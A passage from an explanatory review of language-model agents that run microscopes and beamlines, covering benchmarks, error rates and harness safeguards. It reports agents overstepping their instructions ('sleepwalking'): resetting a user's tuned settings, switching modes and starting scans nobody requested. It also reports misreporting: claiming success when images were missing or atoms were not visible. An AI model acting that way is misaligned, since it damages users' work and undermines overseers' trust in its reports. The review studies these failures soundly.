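An agent's report is therefore poor evidence that it has finished. Simple code could have caught this error by counting the saved images and comparing the stage readbacks with the 25 requested positions. On a real sample, the missing corner could contain the defect the scientist was looking for.

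Sanandiya and colleagues also built GridScope, in which OpenAI models such as GPT-5.1 write a Python script for the whole job. The user can read the script and test it on the simulator before running it on a microscope. A loop over 25 positions is easy to check and runs the same way every time, so this design should suit long, regular tasks better than 50 separate tool calls. The researchers report no error rates for either system, so they have not shown that GridScope makes fewer mistakes.

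The simulator has no collision avoidance, dose limits or vacuum interlocks, and it treats every command as physically possible. GridScope's stage commands are in metres, so a script that moved the stage by 3 instead of 0.000003 might run without an error. Sanandiya and colleagues say that a real instrument would need additional safety checks. Simulators are good for exposing mistakes in counting, order and units, but much less informative about drift, contamination or a fragile sample unless the model includes them.

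### Agents that choose the experiment

In all of these tests, a person decided what to measure. Vida Jamali, Amirali Aghazadeh and Josh Kacher at Georgia Tech want agents to help with that decision too. Their 2026 paper on "thinking microscopes", summarised in Georgia Tech's *Accelerating Discovery With AI* (2026), proposes a group of specialised language-model agents. One might plan an experiment, another simulate the expected result and a third criticise the plan. The agents would compare several hypotheses in parallel and revise the experiment as data arrived.

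Separate roles could help if the critic has information that the planner lacks, such as the result of a simulation. But agents that all rely on the same model and the same description of the sample may make the same mistake. The proposal reports no measured results, so it doesn't show whether separate roles help. In May 2026 the team was still connecting its agents to microscopes at Georgia Tech. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers want people to remain accountable for the experiment and its results, and they call on laboratories to publish failed experiments as well as successful ones. Data from failed experiments would also help with the Berkeley work.

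Agents have made a more limited kind of choice, deciding where to look, since at least 2023. Nanoscience Instruments' *Harnessing the Power of AI for Automated SEM Explorations* describes a video from MIT in which a system called CRESt operated a desktop scanning electron microscope, which scans the surface of a sample. A researcher asked for an image of the boundary between two phases of steel, 80 micrometres wide. The system explored the sample and found the boundary without further help. This was a single demonstration, reported by a company that sells microscopes.

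### What the operator still does

A University of Florida operating procedure for a transmission electron microscope lists much of the work involved in taking an image. The operator loads the specimen, aligns the beam, finds a region of interest, sets the stage height, centres the apertures and sometimes turns a crystal to a particular orientation. TEM Agent handled only part of such a procedure, mainly the focus and lens corrections. People still chose the sample and decided what would count as a useful result.

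Judging beam damage was difficult because brightness statistics cannot reliably distinguish an undamaged particle from one the beam has altered. Wall and colleagues suggest adding image-analysis tools or training a model specifically for electron microscopy. Newer general models may interpret these images better, but that needs testing on the kind of sample in question.

Wall and colleagues still consider it important to keep a person in the loop, and they point out that operators gain experience by running the microscope manually. TEM Agent is meant to help visiting researchers, but a visitor who has only ever asked an agent for a tilt series may not recognise a set of rotated pictures as a mistake.

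## What have agents done on scanning probe microscopes?

In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, tested four language models from 2024. Unlike the Berkeley team, they counted their agent's failures on a scanning probe microscope. Several generations of newer models have since replaced those four, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but newer systems have repeated some of the mistakes.

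### AILA and its 100 tasks

The Delhi team used an atomic force microscope, in which a feedback loop raises and lowers the tip to keep its force on the surface steady.

AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant) controls the microscope with Python code. A planning model passes each request to one of two agents. One agent looks up example code in the instrument's documentation, adapts it and runs it on the microscope. The other analyses images and tunes the feedback loop. An agent that gets stuck begins its reply with "NEED HELP", and AILA passes the task on.

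The researchers tested AILA on AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks they wrote. Some were as simple as withdrawing the tip or setting the image width to 200 nanometres. A harder one required two images of different sizes at the same place, with the friction and roughness of each. The agent that operates the microscope took part in 66 tasks, and most of the others used images already on disk. Each model tried every task three times, and people checked the logs and the microscope's software.

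GPT-4o had the highest success rate, 65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 32.8%. Partly correct answers received half marks, so the success rates are not 100% minus the failure rates in the table.

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common error, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | Faulty code, 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Task sent to the wrong agent, 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |
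| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |

GPT-4o succeeded in 88.3% of the tasks that required only the documentation, such as changing a setting, but in 23.3% of those that also involved analysing an image.

The agent could still complete some longer experiments. In one, it raised the voltage that sets the tip's force from 0.2 to 1.2 volts in steps of 0.2, took an image at each step and plotted the average friction. But when the researchers reworded this request, the agent sometimes completed only part of it. More detailed wording worked better.

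### Answering questions and operating the instrument

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the other models on written materials science questions in earlier benchmarks, but failed far more often than GPT-4o on AFMBench. Mandal and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a field does not translate into the ability to run experiments in it.

The paper's error counts suggest a narrower conclusion, that Claude could usually operate the microscope but was bad at dividing work between AILA's two agents. More than half of its failures came from giving a task to the wrong agent. On tasks that required only the documentation, it scored 85.3%, almost as high as GPT-4o. The researchers repeated the test using MCP and got similar results, so a fault in AILA's original software is an unlikely explanation.

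It is also unclear whether dividing the work among several agents helps. On ten AFMBench tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time with several agents and 58% with one. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of 105 agent designs on an X-ray microscope at the microscope maker Zeiss, using five language models and 53 tests. Extra agents did not consistently improve the results, and they used more text and time.

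Johnson and Abshire also trained a statistical model on the benchmark results to check whether they can be used to predict how well an agent will do on a new task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's predictions scored 0.78 for new agent designs on familiar tests, but only 0.55 for unfamiliar tests. An AFMBench score is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do outside those 100 tasks.

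Models have become much better at the written questions. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,703 multiple-choice questions about images from scanning probe and electron microscopes. Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the right set of answers 58% of the time, and the later Claude Opus 4.7 did so 79% of the time. None of the questions involves operating an instrument, so the scores do not show whether the newer models are equally good at that.

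### Actions nobody requested

GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of its attempts, or about 17 out of 300. Mandal and colleagues call one form of this *sleepwalking*, in which an agent does things it was not asked to do. In one case, they told GPT-4o only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways.

The team posted the paper's first version, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, in January 2025. Its supplement contains complete logs of two other cases. In the first, which took 18 seconds, the user asked the agent to start a scan. The agent looked up example code that included an instruction to change only the requested settings, but it set the scan size, speed and feedback strength to the example's placeholder values anyway. It then lowered the tip to the surface, started the scan and reported that everything had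 gone well.

Lowering the tip is defensible because a scan needs the tip at the surface. Resetting the feedback is harder to justify because it could erase an hour of the user's tuning, and settings that don't suit the sample can prevent the microscope from holding the intended force.

In the second case, the user wanted an image and the surface friction. The agent took the image, found no friction data in it, and switched the microscope to a different operating mode. It then told the user to scan again. A user who did not read the message closely would have continued in the wrong mode.

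A control grant limited to starting a scan would have blocked the other changes, even if every setting was within its permitted range.

AILA restricts the most dangerous operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, by leaving them out of the documentation the agent can search. The agent is also told to use only code from that documentation. But the program that runs the code does not appear to block the omitted functions, so a model that had learned them during training could still call them. Newer models are more likely to know them. The team decided against asking a person to approve risky actions because waiting for replies would slow the experiments.

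### The hidden state of a tip

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) can show individual atoms. It holds a metal tip less than a nanometre above a conducting surface and applies a voltage, which makes electrons cross the gap. This current falls so steeply with distance that the last few atoms of the tip carry almost all of it. If the tip ends in two points of equal length, every feature appears twice in the image, and a loose cluster of atoms on the tip leaves streaks.

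*Tip conditioning* means repairing such a tip inside the microscope. The operator applies a voltage pulse or pushes the tip gently into the surface, then takes another image. Either action can sharpen the tip, blunt it or leave a cluster of atoms stuck to it, and the operator cannot predict which. The work can take an expert hours.

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent at Boston College. They call the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip a *hidden state* because it determines image quality but the instrument cannot report it, so the agent has to infer it from the images. The voltage, current setting and scan area are *public states*, which the agent can read.

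Cheng and colleagues also distinguish hidden states that an agent knows to look for, such as a double tip, from *unmodelled* ones that it has not considered, such as a jammed motor. The agent may start to suspect an unmodelled state only when the measurements stop making sense.

Conditioning an STM tip adds what has been called *action-outcome uncertainty*, because the microscope can deliver exactly the voltage pulse the agent requested and still end up with a worse tip. On an electron microscope, by contrast, a command to tilt the stage to 5° has succeeded if the readback is 5°.

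### How Quailbot works

The Quailbot harness connected the Boston College agents to the microscope's Nanonis controller. A person first writes a *workspace*, a file that lists the settings and actions the agent may use and the measurements that belong to each. The model then has four tools. *Get* reads a setting, *Set* changes one, *Ramp* moves a setting gradually from one value to another, and *Act* runs a named action.

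Quailbot checks every call against the workspace before the call reaches the instrument. It also refuses all Set, Ramp and Act calls unless the operator has enabled them, and it logs each refusal. This protects the microscope from an agent that should only be observing, but a single switch enables all three tools, and the agent can then change anything the workspace allows.

After each state-changing call, Quailbot takes the measurements linked to that action and gives them to the model before its next decision, whether or not the model requests them. These can include the part of an image scanned so far, so the agent can stop a scan that is going wrong. This would be difficult with software such as afspm, which usually waits for a finished file.

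Before the main experiments, a person taught the agent pulsing and *tip shaking*, in which the tip repeatedly punches the surface in a controlled way. At first the agent had to ask permission before acting. It also learned to tell dirt on the surface from faults in the tip, and stored these lessons in memory entries and written procedures. One entry recorded that a sequence of motor movements was safe on this sample but dangerous on another.

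In a final training run, the agent produced a good tip but needed two messages from the operator. One of its mistakes was to ramp up the shaking strength gradually, which made each shake last much longer than it had planned. This was not obvious from the instrument's readings.

### Two successes without human help

In several runs in July 2026, the researchers gave the agent a starting prompt and then sent it no further messages. The sample was iron telluride (FeTe), cooled to 4.5 kelvin. Before the first run, the researchers deliberately damaged the tungsten tip, so that the image was doubled and showed no atoms.

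GPT-5.6 Sol repaired it in 70.8 minutes. It chose a gentler shake than the one it had learned, limiting the feedback strength to 1 micrometre per second instead of 10. During one scan, it saw something rising towards the tip, so it stopped and withdrew. Later, in an area it had expected to be clean, it found a triangular piece of debris and increased its next move by 50%, to 3,000 motor steps. At the new site, it recorded a 50-nanometre-wide image that clearly showed the rows of atoms.

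The researchers measured the improvement with a score called BraggZ. A regular pattern of atoms produces sharp peaks in the image's Fourier transform, which breaks the image down into repeating waves. BraggZ compares the four expected peaks with the background around them:

BraggZ = ¼ Σ (*Sᵢ* − *B*) / *D*

Here *Sᵢ* is the strength of each peak, *B* is the median background, and *D* measures how much the background varies. If *B* were 10 and *D* were 2, for example, peaks with an average strength of 169 would score 79.5.

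The score rose from 20.7 before the run to 295.4 at the end. The tip may not account for all of this increase, because the two images used different settings. The first used 1,000 millivolts and 10 picoamperes. The last used 100 millivolts and 200 picoamperes, settings that bring the tip closer to the surface and usually make atoms easier to see.

BraggZ has no pass mark, so a human STM expert also inspected the raw images and their Fourier transforms and judged the tip ready for measurements.

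The second run used Claude Opus 5 and a different tungsten tip. The microscope's positioner, which moves the tip over long distances, had jammed, and Claude was told this in the starting prompt. Claude made four moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result after each one, whereas every move in the first run had been longer than 1,000 steps. It finished after 116 minutes of active operation with a score of 79.5. The atoms were fainter than in the first run, but the expert accepted this tip too.

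This tip also turned out to be magnetic, which lets an STM image the magnetic pattern of a surface. Cheng and colleagues suggest that agents might be able to prepare such tips systematically, which would be useful. But nobody had asked Claude for a magnetic tip, and the same magnetic pattern appeared in an image from one of the failed experiments, so magnetic tips may just be a common result of pressing a tip into this material.

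The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, the same prompt and the same jammed positioner. It started with moves of 200 and 500 steps but soon went back to between 1,000 and 3,000, and it never produced a usable tip. This suggests that telling a model about a fault is not enough if it cannot work out what to change, but each model had only one run under these conditions.

The two successful models already have newer versions. *NIBench* (2026), a November benchmark for agents in brain imaging, tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and includes GPT-5.6 Sol as an earlier model.

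### Two identical pulses

During its successful run, Claude applied two 5-volt pulses, each lasting 1 millisecond. Before each pulse it moved the tip 216 nanometres away from the area it was imaging, and afterwards it returned to the same area to check the result. The first pulse turned the tip into a cluster with several points, and the second sharpened it.

The two pulses show that conditioning needs feedback, but not that the feedback has to go through a language model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a scripted sequence cannot be sufficient, which is true of a script that applies a fixed number of pulses and stops. But a conventional program can also apply a pulse, check the new image and try again. Earlier systems have used neural networks in this way, and FLEET's *Scanbot* describes an open-source program from Monash University in Australia that sharpens STM tips automatically. A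 language model should be more useful when the problem is something the program's author did not expect.

### A bent tip and a dirty surface

The researchers tested this by deliberately bending a tip without telling the agent. The agent soon reported that it could see the atoms, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent continued until it had a stable tip on a clean area, but the atoms still did not appear. It stopped after trying every procedure it had.

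The agent had noticed that the current kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes, a sign of the tip touching the sample, over smooth areas and not over the debris. It suggested that a second point on the tip was causing the jumps. This may have been partly right, since a bent tip could well touch the surface at a second point, but the agent never concluded that the tip was bent.

The human operator then took over and also failed to get a clear image. The best attempt scored 46.0 and showed the rows of atoms in only one direction. The agent's decision to stop was therefore reasonable. Its early claim of success is more worrying, because without the operator the experiment could have gone ahead with an unusable tip.

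In the next experiment, the agent attributed its failure to the tip, though the main problem was probably the surface. The tip was new and straight, and the agent judged that conditioning it had worked, but every area it could reach was full of impurities. After 222 minutes, the agent stopped trying and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip.

The operator instead exposed a fresh part of the surface by rotating the sample holder 120°, which can only be done by hand. The agent then succeeded in 29 minutes, with one mild shake and no pulses. The tip had probably been nearly good enough already, so following the agent's advice would have meant discarding it needlessly.

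### A positioner that barely moved

When the positioner first jammed, the researchers did not tell the agent. It detected a problem and guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue that held the crystal in place, so it ordered longer moves. It later worked out that the number of steps it had commanded did not measure how far the tip had moved.

The operator explained the fault and raised the positioner's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. Software can change this voltage, but the researchers had left that control out of the agent's workspace for safety. The agent then commanded three moves of 2,000 steps each. By comparing defects in images from before and after the moves, the researchers later found that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nanometres. A working positioner of this type normally moves farther than that in a single step.

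The agent still ended up with a tip that the expert accepted. But if the old area had been unusable, the agent could have kept rescanning it while its log recorded thousands of steps. The harness could detect this by comparing images after every long move and reporting the measured distance, or by warning the agent when the same defects are still in view.

*AIMS* (Qiu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a scanning probe microscope, which uses microwaves to measure how well a material conducts. Cooling the instrument can shift the probe by hundreds of micrometres, so the researchers put triangular gold marks on the chip that point towards the sample. The agent scans an area, compares the marks with an optical image to estimate the probe's position, and then moves the probe.

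In one test, the researchers displaced the probe by about 500 micrometres, and the agent brought it to within 150 micrometres of the centre in six scans. One position estimate was clearly wrong because debris had made the tip retract and spoiled the image. The agent flagged the estimate as unreliable and identified the cause. Reconstructing the image with a Gaussian process then brought the estimate back to the correct quarter of the chip. Qiu and colleagues report that navigation took about 4 hours, compared with 10 hours for people using ordinary scripts.

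The marks let the agent measure a state that had been hidden. Nobody has a comparable way for an agent to measure the arrangement of atoms at the end of an STM tip.

### Models that plan and software that executes

In *Autonomous Laboratory Agent via Customized Domain-Specific Language Model and Modular AI Interface* (2026), Diao, Matsumoto and colleagues at the University of Osaka gave the language model much less to do. It writes a short list of commands, and conventional software carries them out. Their STM works at room temperature, where heat makes the sample drift and the tip unstable.

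One of the system's three specialised models sorts incoming messages, another answers questions about microscopy, and the third writes commands. All three are versions of Phi-4, a small open model, and they share most of their memory, so they can run on one graphics card in the laboratory without a cloud service.

When a user asked for an image a few nanometres wide with visible atoms, the command model planned to condition the tip, correct the drift, set the scan area and start the scan. Separate programs handled the first two steps, which the user had not mentioned. The conditioning program used a neural network to judge the images and poked the surface with the tip when the quality was poor. The drift program kept adjusting until the movement was below 1.45 picometres per second. The microscope then produced a clear image of the silicon surface.

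In written tests, the command model gave exactly the expected commands for 99.3% of direct instructions and 95.2% of requests that described only a goal or a problem. Both results were better than those of OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model with no special training for this microscope. The tests did not measure whether the experiments succeeded.

A program called the text parser checks each command's name and the type of its values against a reference table before the command runs. It ignores anything that does not match and waits for each long operation to finish before starting the next. This stops commands invented by the model from running, but the parser appears to have two weaknesses.

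When a user requested a scan 1,000 nanometres wide, the system refused because the microscope could not reach that far. The language model made this check, since the parser checks only that a value is of the right type. Most of the model's remaining errors after training involved such limits, probably because it is not very sensitive to the size of numbers. The schemas at Northwestern leave these checks to ordinary code.

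The second is that the parser may skip a bad command and still run the rest. If it skipped a bad command to change the scan area, for example, the scan could start on the old area. Bluesky's Queue Server avoids this by rejecting the whole batch.

The biggest difference from Quailbot is that Osaka's language model does not receive the results of its experiments. Only the separate programs use feedback, and they do the jobs they were built for quickly and repeatably. If a tip were bent, though, the conditioning program could only try its usual remedy, and the language model would not be told that the remedy had failed. Diao and colleagues plan to give the model images and other measurements in a later version.

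*Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Tennessee in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided what to measure next and conventional algorithms chose the exact position. The language model received the analysed results after every measurement. The software rejected any plan outside fixed limits, such as a voltage range of 1 to 8 volts, and returned it for correction.

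The sample was a ceramic with regions, called domains, whose electric polarisation points in different directions. A voltage on the microscope's tip can reverse the polarisation. The researchers asked only how the pattern of domains affects this switching. The agent began with a sweep of ±3.5 volts, found the signal noisy and incomplete, and raised the voltage to ±4.0 and then ±4.5. It kept that setting for the remaining measurements so it could compare them. After 13 measurements, 11 of them good, it decided that more would add little and stopped. It was allowed up to 25 decisions.

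The agent also tried three times to measure a weakly polarised spot far from any domain boundary, to separate the effect of weak polarisation from that of being near a boundary. Each attempt landed near a boundary. The researchers' later analysis showed that the image contained no such spot. An algorithm could have shown this from the existing image before the first attempt, but the agent had no tool for checking whether a measurement was possible.

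## What have agents done at synchrotron beamlines?

*Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (Vriza, Prince and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four language models at Argonne National Laboratory, a year before the Tennessee test. The models operated an X-ray nanoprobe, a beamline that focuses X-rays to a very small point and scans it across a sample. Scientists already ran the whole instrument through software, because radiation keeps people out of the room while the beam is on. The spots the models had to find existed, unlike the one the Tennessee agent looked for in its image, but three of the four models often misread where the spots were or sent the wrong command to reach them. Newer models have since replaced all four.

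### Three tasks at the nanoprobe

The system divided the work among several agents. One wrote Python code, another reviewed it, and a third interpreted images. The code called functions that the beamline's staff already used, such as `fly2d` for scanning an area and `mov` for moving to a position. The agents received these functions and a list of motors with short comments.

The easiest task was to scan an area of 100 by 100 micrometres in steps of 1 micrometre, with an exposure of 0.01 seconds. The agent had to choose the right function, motors and parameters, each worth a third of the marks. The two motors needed different numbers of points. One stops for each line, so it needs 101 points to include both ends of the range. The other moves continuously, and the software divides its range into 100 intervals, so it needs 100 points. GPT-4o got the numbers of points wrong in all four trials.

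In the next task, the agent had to find a bright dot in an image and move the beam there. The hardest task used two images of the same area. A diffraction image showed only the particles whose crystals were oriented to diffract the beam, while a fluorescence image showed every particle, including those in clusters. The agent had to find a particle that diffracted strongly and was not part of a cluster.

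Each model tried each task four times. Vriza and colleagues then corrected the agents, stored the corrections and repeated the test, except with o3, which had made no mistakes. The table gives the average scores for whether the code would run correctly.

| Model | Scan an area, before and after correction | Move to a particle | Choose an isolated particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
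| GPT-4o | 67%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42%, 83% | 50%, 63% | 25%, 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33%, 100% | 63%, 88% | 0%, 50% |

Partial marks inflate some of these scores. On the hardest task, GPT-4o earned its initial 50% entirely by calling the right function. It would have measured the wrong spot in all four trials.

The scoring also penalises very different errors equally. If GPT-4o had used 100 points for both motors in the area scan, the lines would have been 1.01 micrometres apart, which hardly matters. After correction, Claude chose the wrong motors in two of its four attempts at the same task, which could move a part of the instrument that should have stayed still. Each mistake lost a third of the marks. Before correction, Claude had lost two thirds for choosing the wrong motors, so part of its improvement in the table may come from inconsistent marking.

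In two trials of the hardest task, Claude found the right particle, at about (−40, 45), but called `movr`, which moves a motor by a given distance, instead of `mov`, which moves it to a given position. If the beam had still been at (0, −40), the position of the dot in the previous task, the command would have sent it to (−40, 5). Both coordinates are within the motors' range of ±50 micrometres, so a limit check would not have caught the error.

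Vriza and colleagues report that Claude also started an unrequested scan in all four initial attempts to move to the bright dot. This resembles the "sleepwalking" that the Delhi team saw on its atomic force microscope. At the beamline, the extra scan wastes time and also exposes the sample to X-rays unnecessarily.

The reviewing agent caught some errors, but the system did not always call it. GPT-4o-mini invented a function in three of its first four attempts at moving to the dot, and the reviewer had not checked the code in any of those three. After the corrections, GPT-4o-mini invented a function again in one trial, even though that trial included a review.

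The four trials amount to fewer than four independent tests. Three used exactly the same wording, with the model's randomness setting at zero, and the fourth used slightly different wording. o3's perfect record therefore shows that it could solve three particular problems, each worded in two ways, but it is little evidence of how often o3 would fail on other samples.

### What the agents learned from corrections

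The agents learned by saving the scientist's advice in a database, without any change to the language models. A background agent read the scientist's messages and, when it found advice worth keeping, stored it with the problem it addressed. When a new request arrived, the system searched for similar problems and added the matching advice to the model's instructions.

To avoid storing duplicates, the system kept a new memory only if it differed enough from the existing ones. It might therefore discard a scientist's correction to earlier advice, because a correction such as "do not use the sample motor" is worded much like the original "use the sample motor".

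Corrections helped most with choosing functions and parameters. Vriza and colleagues conclude that corrections did little to help the models read images, but GPT-4o chose the right particle in none of the trials before correction and in two of the four afterwards. With so few trials, that could be a real improvement or chance.

The researchers also tested the system on a robotic station that makes thin polymer films. They removed the ready-made routines and gave the agents only a map of the station and basic commands for the arm, grippers and other parts. Moving a vial to a clamp, the simplest task, took 8 steps. Moving a substrate, the small plate that carries the film, took 10, and making a complete film took 25.

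For the film, an agent first read a scientific paper to find suitable conditions, which were a coating temperature of 90°C and a speed of 1 millimetre per second. The system then wrote the code and asked a person to approve it before running it.

The models' common mistake was putting steps in the wrong order. GPT-4o-mini released a vial without first closing the clamp meant to hold it. o3 listed all 25 steps for the film, but in three of four trials its code would have failed after 16 steps because it tried to uncap a vial that nothing was holding. In one trial, Claude looked for a vial containing an additive mentioned in the paper, although the user had asked for the polymer alone.

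Before any corrections, the models' code got through an average of 24% to 68% of the film's steps without an error that would have stopped the robot. After corrections, GPT-4o, Claude and o3 all scored 100%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 64%. These scores are for the generated code, not for finished films.

The researchers tested the corrected agents on the same tasks, so the gain mainly shows that the agents could retrieve and apply a lesson they had just received. This ability is useful at a facility where visitors often ask for the same routine. The gain is weaker evidence that an agent taught to make one film could make a different one. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini needed more corrections than GPT-4o or Claude, but does not give the numbers.

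### Focusing and searching with EAA

A later Argonne system uses ordinary code for more of the work that Vriza's agents had difficulty with. In *EAA*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this system, called Experiment Automation Agents, with GPT-5 at beamline 2-ID-D, which maps chemical elements by their X-ray fluorescence. They describe one run of each of three tasks.

The first task was to focus a zone plate, a disc of fine concentric rings that acts as a lens for X-rays. The researchers gave the agent a test target with thin chromium lines, a starting position of −200 millimetres and a procedure to follow. The agent scanned across one line, and the software fitted a bell-shaped curve to the signal. The curve's width at half its height measures how blurred the line is, so the best focus gives the narrowest curve.

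Moving the zone plate also shifts the image sideways, so the next scan could easily miss the line. After each move, the agent took a new image of the area and judged whether it overlapped with the previous one. If the two images overlapped, the software calculated the shift and gave the agent the position for the next scan. If not, a separate agent moved and zoomed until it found the area again.

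The agent started with steps of 2 millimetres. At −192 the line became wider, so the agent concluded that the best focus lay between −194 and −192 and searched there in smaller steps. The line was narrower at −193.5 than at −193.7, and the agent chose −193.5. It tried eight positions in total, including the first.

A conventional search program could have chosen similar positions from the same widths. The language model was more useful at the start, when the image was so blurred that the first scan showed no clear peak. The agent scanned again instead of moving on, which broke the expected order of steps and triggered a software warning. Du and colleagues had designed the warning so that the agent could ignore it for a good reason.

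The second task was to find a Siemens star, a disc of radial spokes used to test image sharpness, from a description in words alone. The sample was a pattern of tiny gold shapes, many of which looked alike in a coarse scan. The researchers suggested a search area, an image size and a step size, and told the agent to begin with a grid. They also said that a disc of concentric circles would not count.

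Part of the star appeared in the sixth image. The agent then took smaller steps and stopped after the eighth image, with the star roughly centred. Du and colleagues point out that the star's centre was already visible in the seventh image. A person could have read its coordinates from the axes and centred the star exactly in one move.

In the last task, a user asked the agent through a chat window to scan part of a sample, a group of dog lymph node cells treated with strontium chloride. The user sent an image of the whole area and a screenshot of the part to scan, without coordinates. The agent matched the two images and scanned at *x* = 4250, *y* = −700, the centre of the feature.

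The user then asked for a tighter view and three scans with steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 micrometres, with no more than 200 points in either direction. The agent chose an area of 120 by 80 micrometres for the first scan. At 0.5 micrometres, 200 points cover only 100 micrometres, and at 0.2 they cover 40, so the agent reduced the area for the finer scans. It ran all three without further help. A hardware buffer fault, unrelated to the agent, left the right side of the two finest images missing.

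Du and colleagues also compared several models away from the beamline, with 10 trials each. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview all made every call needed to take four images in a square. They differed more when asked to read the position of a crosshair from an image's axes. GPT-4o was wrong by 32 pixels on average, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview was within 5 but took more than 30 seconds. A program that locates the crosshair would be faster and more accurate, so it makes sense to give the agent one even if the model can manage without it.

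### A boundary in a semiconductor chip

Scientists often want to find features whose position and appearance vary from sample to sample, unlike Siemens stars, which have a known shape. In a trial that Argonne reported on 5 October 2026, an agent searched a semiconductor chip for the boundary between two regions. According to Antipov's *ИИ впервые сел за пульт рентгеновского микроскопа* (2026), the search began deep inside one region, so nobody could give the agent the boundary's coordinates in advance. In the nanoprobe session described earlier, the agent started from an image that already showed the boundary.

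The agent scanned a small area, examined the image, chose a direction and moved the next scan that way. When it reached the boundary, it switched to a more detailed scan.

The agent needed images within seconds. The nanoprobe used ptychography, the same method as the Berkeley electron experiment, which reconstructs an image from the scattering patterns of overlapping spots. According to Antipov, a modern instrument can produce millions of patterns in a few hours, and conventional processing can take hours or days. Argonne trained a model called PtychoFM that reconstructs the image almost as fast as the data arrive. Meta's Segment Anything Model 3 then outlined the regions in the image, and the agent used these outlines to decide where to go.

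The agent therefore depended on two other models, and an error in either could mislead it. For example, if PtychoFM produced a false edge, the agent could stop at a boundary that did not exist. A slower conventional reconstruction of the final scan would be a good check.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that the team ran the segmentation model through a computing service shared with other Argonne users. If that service were interrupted, the search could stop even if the beamline was working, so the agent needs a safe way to wait.

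People set the scientific goal, and the agent could carry out by itself only the operations that the developers considered low-risk. It had to ask a person for approval or further instructions before doing anything riskier, or when it was uncertain. Neither Antipov nor MoveTheNeedle.news lists the low-risk operations or reports how often the agent asked for help, so it is hard to tell how independent it was during the search.

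The rule about uncertainty also depends on how well the agent judges its own certainty. At Boston College, an agent confidently reported atoms that its operator could not see. Rules based on the operation itself, such as requiring approval for every move beyond a certain distance, do not depend on that judgement.

Neither account names the language model that directed the search or gives the number of attempts. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that Argonne published no comparison with an experienced operator and no success rate for different chips. The trial shows that fast reconstruction can let an agent steer a search, but not whether the agent saves beamtime. A fair comparison would include a simple program that uses the same fast images and scans outwards in a spiral until the pattern changes.

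The trial belongs to SYNAPS-I, a project of several US laboratories, led by Berkeley Lab. ASNT's *Radiographic Testing* reports that the project started with ptychography to build and test its platform. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes related work on navigating samples and reconstructing images in real time. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, software in one Brookhaven test reconstructed 200 ptychographic images per second, and live images in another determined which regions to scan in more detail.

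### An offset that the readback cannot show

All of these searches assumed that the motors' reported positions were right. In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an "agentic X-ray scientist" that found and corrected an unexpected motor offset while aligning a sample.

An offset is a constant difference between the position a motor reports and the true position of the part it moves. Rereading the position cannot reveal the offset, because the readback contains the same error, so the evidence has to come from the measurements.

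In a common alignment procedure, the operator raises a flat sample into the beam and watches the detector signal fall as the sample blocks the X-rays. When the signal reaches half its original level, the sample's surface is in the middle of the beam. If this happens at a height of 0.3 millimetres instead of the expected 0, something is out of place by 0.3 millimetres.

That result could mean that the motor is at fault or that the sample was mounted 0.3 millimetres too low. Scanning a reference object fixed to the stage can distinguish the two. If the reference is also off by 0.3 millimetres, the motor's zero has probably shifted, but if it appears in its usual place, it is more likely that the sample was mounted too low.

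If only the sample is low, the agent can raise it. If the agent resets the motor's zero instead, every position saved under the old zero will be wrong for the next sample. Resetting the zero should therefore require more evidence than an ordinary move, and the next user has to know about it.

### Tests without a beam

Developers can test code written by an agent on a simulated beamline, as they do with simulated electron microscopes. EnvTrace evaluates such code by its effects in the simulation rather than by how closely its text matches a reference answer.

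Comparing what the beamline does is fairer than comparing the text of the programs, because many programs can do the same job. Two programs might move *x* and *y* in a different order, or one might use a loop where the other lists every step. A text comparison would mark these as different even if the beamline did the same thing. It could also miss the importance of a one-letter difference, such as `mov` versus `movr`.

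A good simulated test has to start from realistic conditions and vary the beam's starting position. If the beam always started at (0, 0), `mov` and `movr` would send it to the same place, and the test would miss Claude's mistake at the nanoprobe. The test also has to compare everything that happened along the way, not only the final positions, because the beam could end up in the right place even if Claude ran scans nobody had requested.

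A virtual beamline published in 2026 has checks that block a measurement until the user confirms that a sample is mounted and aligned. Checking only the parameters of a scan command would not detect an empty holder, so an agent could write a correct command and still waste beamtime.

The confirmation only helps if the user checks the sample, and a user who has clicked "yes" 20 times may do so again without looking. On a real beamline, software could also compare the detector signal with and without the sample in the beam, which would often catch an empty holder.

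Like the simulated microscopes, a simulated beamline can reproduce only the hardware faults its author included. The buffer fault that cut off EAA's images, for example, would not have appeared in a simulation unless someone had added it.

### Comparisons that are missing

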